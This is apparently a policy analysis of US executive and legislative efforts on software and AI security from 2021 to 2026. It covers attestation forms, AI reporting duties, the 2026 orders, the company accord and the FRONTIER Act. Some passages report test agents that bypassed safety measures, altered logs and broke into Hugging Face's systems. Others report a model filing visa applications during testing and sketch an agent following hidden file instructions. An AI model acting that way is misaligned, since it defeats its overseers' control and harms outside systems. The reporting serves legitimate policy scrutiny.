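In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and federal agencies installed it. Biden signed Executive Order 14028 after the attack, on 12 May 2021. Its software section (Federal Register, 2021) directed NIST to identify secure ways of developing software and OMB to make agencies require them.

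NIST issued its guidance on 4 February 2022, according to OMB (2022). The order gave OMB 30 days from then to act, but agencies did not get detailed instructions until 14 September, when Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). In it, she told agencies to obtain a signed attestation from the producer before using new software or a major new version of software already in use. The memorandum covered cloud services as well as programs that agencies install themselves, so it would have applied to most AI products that agencies buy.

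CISA released the final form on 11 March 2024. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to attest that it consistently did four things:

- It built software in separate, protected environments, with multi-factor login, encryption of sensitive data such as passwords, and monitoring for attacks.
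- It made a good-faith effort to keep its own code and any outside components secure.
- It kept records of where the code and components came from, as far as feasible.
- It ran automated checks for vulnerabilities before each release, had a process for dealing with what they found, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

The company also promised to tell its government customers if it stopped doing any of this. A wilfully false statement could be a crime. A company that could not sign could list the missing practices, explain how it reduced the risk and submit a plan, and the agency could then ask OMB for more time. A company could also attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of signing. CISA estimated that the form would take three hours and twenty minutes to complete, not counting the work of carrying out the practices.

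If the forty-person company had sold its coding agent to a civilian agency in 2025, it would have signed the form for its own code and the systems used to write it. The model it rents would probably have counted as a third-party component, whose developer did not have to sign anything. The form might have made it harder for an attacker to tamper with the agent before delivery, as attackers did with SolarWinds's software. But it did not limit what the agent could open on the agency's network or stop it from following instructions hidden in a file.

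### The purchasing regulation that never came

Biden's 2021 order also called for a clause in the government-wide FAR and gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to recommend the wording. Once the council that maintains the FAR issued a final rule, agencies were to remove noncompliant software from their large standing contracts. This would have given the requirement much more force, because a supplier could have lost access to many agencies at once.

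More than four years later, the council had not proposed the clause. The Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), dated 22 September 2025, gave June 2026 as the estimated date for a proposal. On 23 June 2026 the council proposed a rewrite of the FAR's security rules, but *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) does not mention software attestation in its summary of the rewrite.

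The government has had similar trouble getting other executive orders into the FAR. In November 2010 President Obama ordered a common system for handling controlled unclassified information. The council first proposed a government-wide contract clause for it in January 2025, and the June 2026 rewrite contained a second proposal. Cassidy and colleagues report that the new version would give contractors 72 hours to report an incident, up from eight. The new version may well be a better rule, but it was still a proposal more than fifteen years after the order.

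A president's term can also end before agencies finish a rule. Eight days after the software order, Biden issued another order asking the council to consider making major suppliers disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. According to the Federal Register's agenda, the agencies withdrew the resulting proposal on 13 January 2025 because they lacked the time to finish it under Biden. Trump revoked the order behind the proposal a week later.

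On 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, Biden tried again to add software attestation to federal contracts. In Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), he acknowledged that some suppliers promised good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. He gave OMB 30 days to recommend a new clause, and the FAR Council another 120 days to review it and start amending the FAR.

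Under the new clause, suppliers would have sent CISA their attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would have checked that every attestation was complete and tested a sample against the evidence. The national cyber director, a White House official, would have published the results with the suppliers' names and could have referred failures to the attorney general. This would have given suppliers a stronger reason to make sure their attestations were true.

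### How the requirement ended

Trump amended Biden's January order on 6 June 2025, 141 days after Biden signed it. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) removed the provisions for the new clause, the evidence and the published results. The council's deadline would have been nine days after the amendment if OMB and the council had used all their time.

Trump kept much of the technical work. He told NIST to publish a preliminary update of its secure software framework by 1 December 2025 and a final version within 120 days of that. He also told the defence and homeland security secretaries and the director of national intelligence to add flaws in AI software to their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. Neither instruction placed direct duties on suppliers.

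Trump's order gives no reason for removing the attestation provisions. GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order*, citing a White House fact sheet, described the change as rolling back "burdensome" software requirements. In *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), the Congressional Research Service wrote that earlier administrations had tried to consolidate cybersecurity responsibilities in the federal government, while Trump's order passed some of them to industry and removed others.

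The basic form lasted another seven months because Trump had left the 2021 order in place. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement in a two-page memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Russell Vought, who was again running OMB, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks and had failed to address insecure hardware.

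The word "unproven" is fair, because Biden acknowledged in his January order that a signature did not guarantee good security. Biden chose to check the signatures, however, while Vought made them optional. The complaint about hardware is weaker, because OMB could have added hardware requirements without withdrawing the software requirements. Vought told agencies to develop policies for both but set no common minimum for either.

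Withdrawing the form may not reduce the burden for every supplier. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the form as one of the few standard cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all agencies, and warns that suppliers will now have to track requirements by agency or even by contract. A supplier with one government customer may have less to do, but one with twenty could face twenty different questionnaires instead of one form.

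Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and may still ask suppliers for the attestation form. They can also require suppliers by contract to provide a list of a product's software components on request. For a cloud service, the list must describe the live system that customers use. A law firm's alert, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), predicted that many agencies would keep using the old form or make requests contract by contract until they wrote a replacement.

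Vought did not mention forms that suppliers had already signed. Under CISA's instructions, a signed form also covers later versions of the product until the company tells the agency that its practices have changed. A supplier that let its practices lapse after January 2026 without telling the agency might therefore still face a claim that it misled its customer.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes that the 2021 order also has not been revoked. The order tells OMB to require agencies to follow NIST's guidance on secure software, but OMB now treats that guidance as optional. Suppliers and members of the public have little chance of challenging this in court, because executive orders normally state that they create no enforceable rights. An order can lose most of its practical effect without a president revoking it.

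### Biden's reporting duty for large AI models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act to cover developers that sold nothing to the government. The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, which was above any publicly known model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

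Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and who held those weights. They also had to report the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. As in the Banks–Gillibrand bill of 2026, a developer had to describe its security but did not have to meet a minimum standard. Unlike that bill, the order also covered developers without a Pentagon contract.

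The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the duty. On 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline, the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, then conducted a pilot survey. On 11 September, the bureau proposed a regulation that would have required developers to notify it every quarter if they planned a large training run or computing cluster within six months. Developers would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security and testing.

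The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their July platform, two months before the bureau published its proposal. A developer therefore had good reason to wait for the election before deciding whether to build a permanent reporting system.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 executive actions that he revoked in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and AI appears only in the title of Biden's order. Three days later, Trump signed a separate order on AI, and the White House argued in an accompanying fact sheet that Biden had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements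 on companies and threatened American leadership in the technology.

Some critics also argued that a law passed for defence production could not legally support a continuing duty on AI companies in peacetime. No court decided the question before the revocation.

### What outlasted the AI order

The White House told two of Trump's policy advisers to review what agencies had done under the orders he revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. Revoking the orders did not automatically cancel all of the actions, and the effects depended on the form each had taken.

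The reversals affected NIST's publications least. In July 2024, NIST finished an AI supplement to its secure software framework, with advice on protecting model weights and training data. It did not withdraw the supplement when Trump revoked the order. The advice was voluntary both before and after the revocation, so there was less to repeal.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST, also survived in altered form. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models for testing before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and reduced its emphasis on safety, but it continued to test models with both companies. The agreements were voluntary and never depended on the reporting duty.

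Biden's order also led to an OMB memorandum of March 2024 on how agencies should use AI. OMB replaced it in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers, inventories of AI systems and minimum precautions for the riskiest uses. The inventories had the strongest legal basis, since Congress had required them in the defence act for fiscal 2023.

The reporting duty itself had much less lasting effect. It had not become a contract term, so agencies could not continue it through signed agreements. Many developers kept testing their models and publishing some of the results, but they had started before the order. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. The developers' later conduct is therefore weak evidence that the order changed company practice.

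### Fifteen months to a neutrality clause

These policies ended because the presidency changed hands, but that does not explain why they were slow to begin. Trump's own order on "woke" AI, signed on 23 July 2025, is a useful comparison because the same administration has handled every step. Harper reports that the order requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to avoid favouring an ideology.

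The order gave OMB 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance, and OMB published its memorandum in December. Agencies then had 90 days, until March 2026, to adopt procedures. The Pentagon's contracting office sent its templates to purchasing officials on 20 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the order. The department may have issued less detailed instructions earlier.

John Tenaglia, the official who signed the Pentagon memo, told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory. They received a template for choosing what a supplier must disclose, standard text for bid requests, and contract language they could adapt to the risk of each purchase. According to Harper, an attachment includes a warning that contractors further from the model's developer may have less information to give. This would affect the forty-person company, which can describe its own coding agent but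 may know little about how the developer trained the model inside it.

The Pentagon could issue the templates without amending the FAR or setting up a new inspection system. Terms on agent permissions and logs could be issued the same way, though they would probably need more technical work. The neutrality terms could also end after the next election. If a new president dropped the policy on 20 January 2029, the Pentagon would have had its templates for 27 months.

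### Speed and reversibility in practice

| Policy | Order signed | Next detailed step | Reached companies | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attestation | 12 May 2021 | OMB memorandum after 16 months | After about 37 months for critical software and 40 for other software | 23 January 2026 |
| Reports on large AI models | 30 October 2023 | Proposed regulation after about 10 months | After 3 months | 20 January 2025 |
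| Neutrality in AI purchases | 23 July 2025 | OMB memorandum after about 5 months | Pentagon contract language after almost 15 months | Still in force |

The reporting duty supports the argument that executive policy can move quickly. Officials imposed it in three months, half the time Congress later gave the Pentagon just to write a policy for its own AI. But conditions were unusually favourable, because a statute already let officials demand information, very few companies were involved, and nobody had to write a security standard first.

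Attestation had to reach thousands of software producers and took over three years, less time than CMMC's self-assessments but more than either part of the Huawei ban. About eighteen months of that time passed between OMB's memorandum and the final form. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to seek public comment and OMB approval before they send a standard form to many companies, and CISA received 110 sets of comments. Executive policy doesn't need a vote in Congress, but agencies must still follow some procedures that Congress has imposed on them.

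These delays matter more when a president has only four years. Biden signed the software order in his fourth month in office. According to JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*, agencies had three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for other software. For most software, the deadline fell in September 2024, about four months before Biden left office.

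There is good evidence that executive policy is easy to correct. Young had told agencies to collect the first attestations by 11 June 2023, but CISA had not finished the form. On 9 June, OMB issued a second memorandum that tied collection to the form's approval. Without that memorandum, agencies would have had to collect statements in different formats or ask OMB for extensions. Congress was less flexible about the Huawei ban and refused Vought's 2019 request for two more years.

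But a correction can come too late, as Biden's plan to check the attestations did. It can also remove a policy without evidence that the policy failed. Vought offered no figures on suppliers' costs or on breaches among companies that had signed attestations, and he did not need to. An agency repealing a regulation on the same subject would normally have needed a new rulemaking.

A FAR clause would have made attestation somewhat harder to undo but would not have guaranteed enforcement. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside checks with a memorandum, even though they were part of a regulation. FedRAMP, which Congress put into statute three months after Young's attestation memorandum, kept its legal basis when a new president took office.

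Executive policy does have the advantage of keeping up with technical guidance more easily than regulation. Young required agencies to follow NIST's guidance and "any subsequent updates", so OMB did not have to approve each new edition. A regulation would normally have stayed tied to one edition. This flexibility would be valuable in rules on AI agents, since NIST is still drafting much of the relevant guidance.

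The form was less flexible than the memorandum behind it because suppliers signed a fixed list of practices, and changing that list could require another round of paperwork approval. Biden's January 2025 order would have added parts of NIST's next update to OMB's requirements and then to the form. Trump deleted those steps in June but kept the update, so NIST could improve its advice without changing what suppliers had to do.

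For most software, agencies had to collect attestations for only about sixteen and a half months before OMB withdrew the requirement. A supplier could fill in the form in an afternoon, but separating its development systems and replacing unsafe tools could take much longer. A supplier that expected the requirement to last only until the next change of president had a reason to postpone that work and ask for an extension.

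## The executive orders of 2026 on advanced AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security on 2 June 2026, four months after his budget office withdrew the software attestation requirement. The order set deadlines for federal agencies but asked AI developers only to cooperate. A national security memorandum followed three days later. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which the companies promised to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors.

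None of these documents requires developers to meet a minimum level of security. The Pentagon issued the most detailed rules of the year in September, when it told its own software teams how to handle code written by AI.

### What agencies had to do

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies either 30 or 60 days for nearly every task.

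| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July 2026 |
| Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's systems | Defence secretary | 2 July |
| Issue directives on defending civilian federal systems, and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
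| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Develop classified tests and a voluntary framework for frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The first two tasks are hard to fail because the order contains no measure of success. An agency can "prioritize" cyber defence by moving a few projects up a list. CISA's task is firmer because its directives are binding, but Trump left their content almost entirely to CISA. A directive requiring agencies to repair known flaws faster would satisfy the order even if it did not cover the permissions or logs of AI agents.

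CISA must also make it easier for states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This provision places no new duty on the operators.

The clearinghouse addresses duplicate and unsorted reports of software flaws, a problem that AI has made worse. If three companies used their models to scan the same free software library, each might send the library's volunteer maintainer two hundred reports, many about the same flaws. The maintainer could spend weeks sorting them while attackers exploit the worst flaw. A clearinghouse could divide the scanning among the companies, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. Companies would take part voluntarily.

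The order provides no new money for the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in fiscal 2027. It also warned that collecting threat data and sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to them.

It is hard to tell how well agencies kept to the timetable. The Congressional Research Service briefing dates from 9 July, a week after the first deadlines, and lists the due dates but not which tasks agencies had finished or which directives CISA had issued. The order doesn't require progress reports or require the government to name the developers that join the voluntary framework, and little information about work such as classified testing becomes public.

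### Early access to frontier models

Under section 3, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be in cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The decision is based on classified tests. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

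If a developer planned to give its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, the government could get access as early as 30 January. In February, government testers might find that the model can break into the control software of water utilities. The software's maker could then start fixing the flaw, and some utilities could use the model to search for similar flaws before the model's public release.

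The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered access for three days would still be within the framework. Section 3 also gives the government no power to delay a release if the tests go badly. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the text does not specify how the period would apply to a developer that skipped that stage and released directly to the public.

The main threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting requirement was the amount of computing used to train a model, which developers could calculate themselves. A capability test is better at catching small models that turn out to be dangerous, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to stay just below the threshold. But with a secret test, developers have to ask the government whether the rules apply.

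The threshold also doesn't depend on how a model is used. The forty-person company's coding agent could have access to important Army software and still fall outside section 3, because its model is no better than others at finding and exploiting flaws. The Congressional Research Service warned that officials might define the framework's covered models too narrowly and that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

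Before Trump signed, the main dispute was over the length of the review. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had planned to sign that version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. O'Brien (2026) reported that he was concerned the policy could weaken America's technological edge.

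CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reported that many AI companies preferred a shorter review because models were developing quickly. For a company that releases a new model every three months, a 90-day review would last the whole time between releases. According to CNN, a meeting of Trump's senior advisers and cabinet officials on 1 June helped to push the revised order through, and he signed it the next day.

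Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the rest of the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The only other notable difference BGR found was that the order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. This gave NIST, part of the Commerce Department, a formal role in the work.

Cutting the maximum by two-thirds would have mattered more in a binding rule. Here a developer could always offer less than the maximum, so the figure probably mainly affects what companies and officials come to see as normal.

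### Licensing and computer crime

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. An official therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for telling a developer to wait for approval. The limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers officials have under other laws. Congress could still create a licence, and Trump or a later president could delete the limit with another order.

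Officials went much further than section 3 when they made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such action affects companies' compliance with the order. Developers may be more willing to volunteer a model for review if they believe the government might otherwise act against it after release, or less willing if they fear the review will supply evidence for such action.

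Lawyers expected the voluntary scheme to have lasting effects. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed to the order's "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's tests and the review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once the NSA has working tests and staff to run them, a law making the reviews compulsory could take effect much sooner, as the FedRAMP statute did.

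TechTarget questioned whether the reviews would remain voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. A purchasing office might favour bidders that take part, or ask for early access as a contract term. Section 3(c) does not clearly rule out either practice, since a company that refused could still release its model to everyone else.

In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. An executive order cannot create a crime, so he relied on three existing statutes, which cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud.

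These laws fit a case in which a thief hides instructions in an invoice so that a bookkeeper's agent pays the wrong account, because the thief intends to deceive and uses the agent as a tool. They fit much less well when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. The main federal computer-crime offences require intentional or knowing access without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer intended what its agent did.

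A civil suit may settle part of this question first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-access law and argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying its model acted autonomously.

### The June memorandum

Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and it directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum presented the Pentagon's May agreements with eight AI companies as a historic step.

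As a condition of this expansion, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and operate in accordance with the law. An Army official could cite those words to demand a way to halt the coding agent, which sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act do not mention. But without a test for these qualities, officials could not settle disagreements about whether a system has them. In its August solicitation, the Army asked for a switch that works within seconds, while another office might call an agent controllable if an administrator can shut it down by the end of the day.

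The memorandum also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include shared information, joint testing and research, and technical support. Developers may therefore get help from national security agencies in guarding their model weights, but they have no new duty to accept it.

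Like other instructions to officials, the memorandum depends on the president's authority over them. If the Pentagon adopted an agent that nobody could reliably stop, Trump could order it to withdraw the agent or dismiss the people responsible. The supplier would face consequences only under its contract.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed two easily confused documents on 29 September. One, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is an executive order on terminology that directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

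The definition could matter for security because the 2026 defence act uses two different definitions of AI in neighbouring sections. But only Congress can put a new definition into statute. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the order left existing laws unchanged.

The other document is the accord, whose title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

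1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
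4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer addresses a problem that fits poorly into sections 1512 and 1513: an agent that breaks into a system even though nobody has attacked the agent. However, the published description of the controls does not mention the theft of weights, which is central to section 1513. The promises that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 were more specific on this point, because they covered unreleased weights.

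Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had previously committed to them. The external audit and the board committee could still make a difference, because they would give people outside the development team a reason to ask for evidence.

The accord had no dates at first, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable that the six companies had accepted. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

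| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt internal minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | January 2027 |

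A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may not be able to start properly until February, because the companies have another month after hiring them to set the standards for their controls.

### Who checks the companies

Each company hires its own auditor. Financial audits work the same way, but financial auditors need a licence and follow common standards. The accord's clause on auditors requires independence but sets no qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the accord, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the concern is reasonable, since even CMMC has a body that accredits its assessors.

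The wording of the auditor's task may be a bigger weakness. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer's standard is to review one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it does this and give it a clean report, even if the sample is too small to catch a rare break-in. A common minimum standard would prevent this, but the companies have agreed only to write internal standards.

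The main government overseer is a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump announced it on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

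By the middle of October the task force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the task force's warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report incidents, and a task force can't create that duty merely by asking. But companies that hope for government contracts have a strong reason to comply.

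Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that missed the December deadline would break no rule, though it would risk bad publicity and a displeased president. That may be a serious threat to a company that needs federal permits or contracts, but it depends on that president's priorities.

Ordinary law may add some pressure to follow the accord. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, so it could bring a case against a developer that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit. Investors could also bring claims against a developer that sells shares if it misled them about its controls. Both risks come from false statements, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would largely avoid them.

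### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

An agency can write much more specific rules for itself. The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, has 37 pages and covers software development in general. Harper quotes its requirements on AI at length:

- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety.
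- Teams must treat code from an AI as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write.
- Each project must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software.
- Staff may not put non-public code or documents into an AI service unless the service runs on the department's systems or the department has approved it.
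- For approved services, officials want contractual guarantees that the supplier will not share government data and prompts or use them to train models for others.

Suppose an Army team uses the forty-person company's coding agent to update its logistics software. The agent rewrites the login page and corrects a spelling mistake in a menu. A person must approve the login change, while the spelling correction goes through ordinary review. The team also records which model wrote the code. If the agent passes some jobs to a DeepSeek model, an accurate record should show that. The instruction therefore already does part of what the Senate committee's "functional bill of materials" would do by statute.

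The instruction binds Pentagon staff, but its terms on data could also apply to the company through its contract. The company would then have to promise to keep the Army's code out of the training data of any commercial model. It would probably need the same promise from the large developer whose model it rents, since that developer would also see the prompts.

These rules control what enters the Army's software better than they control what the agent does while working on it. If a hidden instruction in a project file led the agent to insert a backdoor, a reviewer could spot it. But if the agent found an old password and used it to change a second program directly, the change might never reach a reviewer. Preventing that would require limiting the agent's access. Human review can also become a formality when an agent produces more code in an hour than a person can read in a day. The instruction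 partly allows for this by requiring approval only for critical functions, though teams will have to decide which functions are critical.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, could issue the instruction without a vote in Congress or an amendment to the purchasing regulations, and she or a successor could revise it the same way. That is an advantage for rules on tools that change every few months. Frequent revisions would burden suppliers relatively little, because the instruction mostly governs the department's own staff.

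### The argument over voluntary security

The administration's first argument for working with companies is that doing so protects innovation. In the June order, Trump refused to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, and a White House spokesperson told CNN that the order reflected a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation with security. This concern is strongest for rules that delay a release, since a compulsory 90-day review would hurt a developer in a fast-moving market. A duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours raises much less concern because it would not delay a release.

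Trump has also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. This is true of an inspector with a checklist, and it explains why the government needs the developers' help. But the June order relies on the NSA being able to measure the models' cyber capabilities. If the NSA can do that for companies that volunteer, it could also do it for companies required by law to take part, provided they gave it the same access.

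The evidence from September on how well the companies police themselves is mixed. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and no law appears to have forced it to. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored its employees' concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Halting one rollout doesn't show that a company will do the same when a rival is about to release a better model.

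Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center put this objection most strongly, telling NPR that competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions whose harms fall on the public, and that the remedy is "robust legal liability" and regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. A company that pays for only part of the damage from an incident has too little reason to prevent it, even if its managers are conscientious.

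Supporters of the accord can reply that a law isn't available. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but adds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that other questions about governing frontier models remain unanswered. Voluntary audits that start in 2027 may well do more good than a statute that passes in 2029. Johnson's point about obsolescence also applies to a law that specifies technical settings, but a duty to report a theft or submit to an audit should stay relevant for longer.

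The two approaches are compatible, and some people support both. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, backed the June order and said he "would go farther" by making reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told the same outlet that voluntary reviews were not enough and called on Congress to act. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the September accord as "a start", and its text says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

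## Proposals for a general US law on AI security

A general statute could apply to AI developers that have no government contracts. Congress can impose fines on these developers and charge them fees to help fund a regulator. Congress can also override state laws, which purchasing rules generally leave in place.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. In early June they had released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill covers only frontier model developers.

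### The agent incidents of 2026

*Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports on a letter from members of Congress about an incident at OpenAI. According to the letter, an independent review of 26 August found that hundreds of OpenAI's internal test agents had organised themselves, bypassed safety measures, altered log files and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The letter says that no person had authorised this and that OpenAI did not know about it for a week. OpenAI's agents also reached US government websites in 2026. Purchasing rules offer little protection in such cases, because the affected organisation has not bought the agent.

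The incidents quickly entered the debate in Congress. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. She appears to have meant the Hugging Face incident.

The letter Camden reported came in mid-September from ten House members of both parties, led by Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They told Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, that companies' own reports and internal tests were not enough to protect critical infrastructure, and asked for quick action on AI bills that committees had already approved.

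None of the four bills that Camden names would have directly prevented the incident, in which test agents got into another company's servers. One would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for public reporting on training data and algorithms. The others concern access to research computing, federal agencies' use of AI, and AI's environmental effects.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

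The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
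| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period | Retain a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

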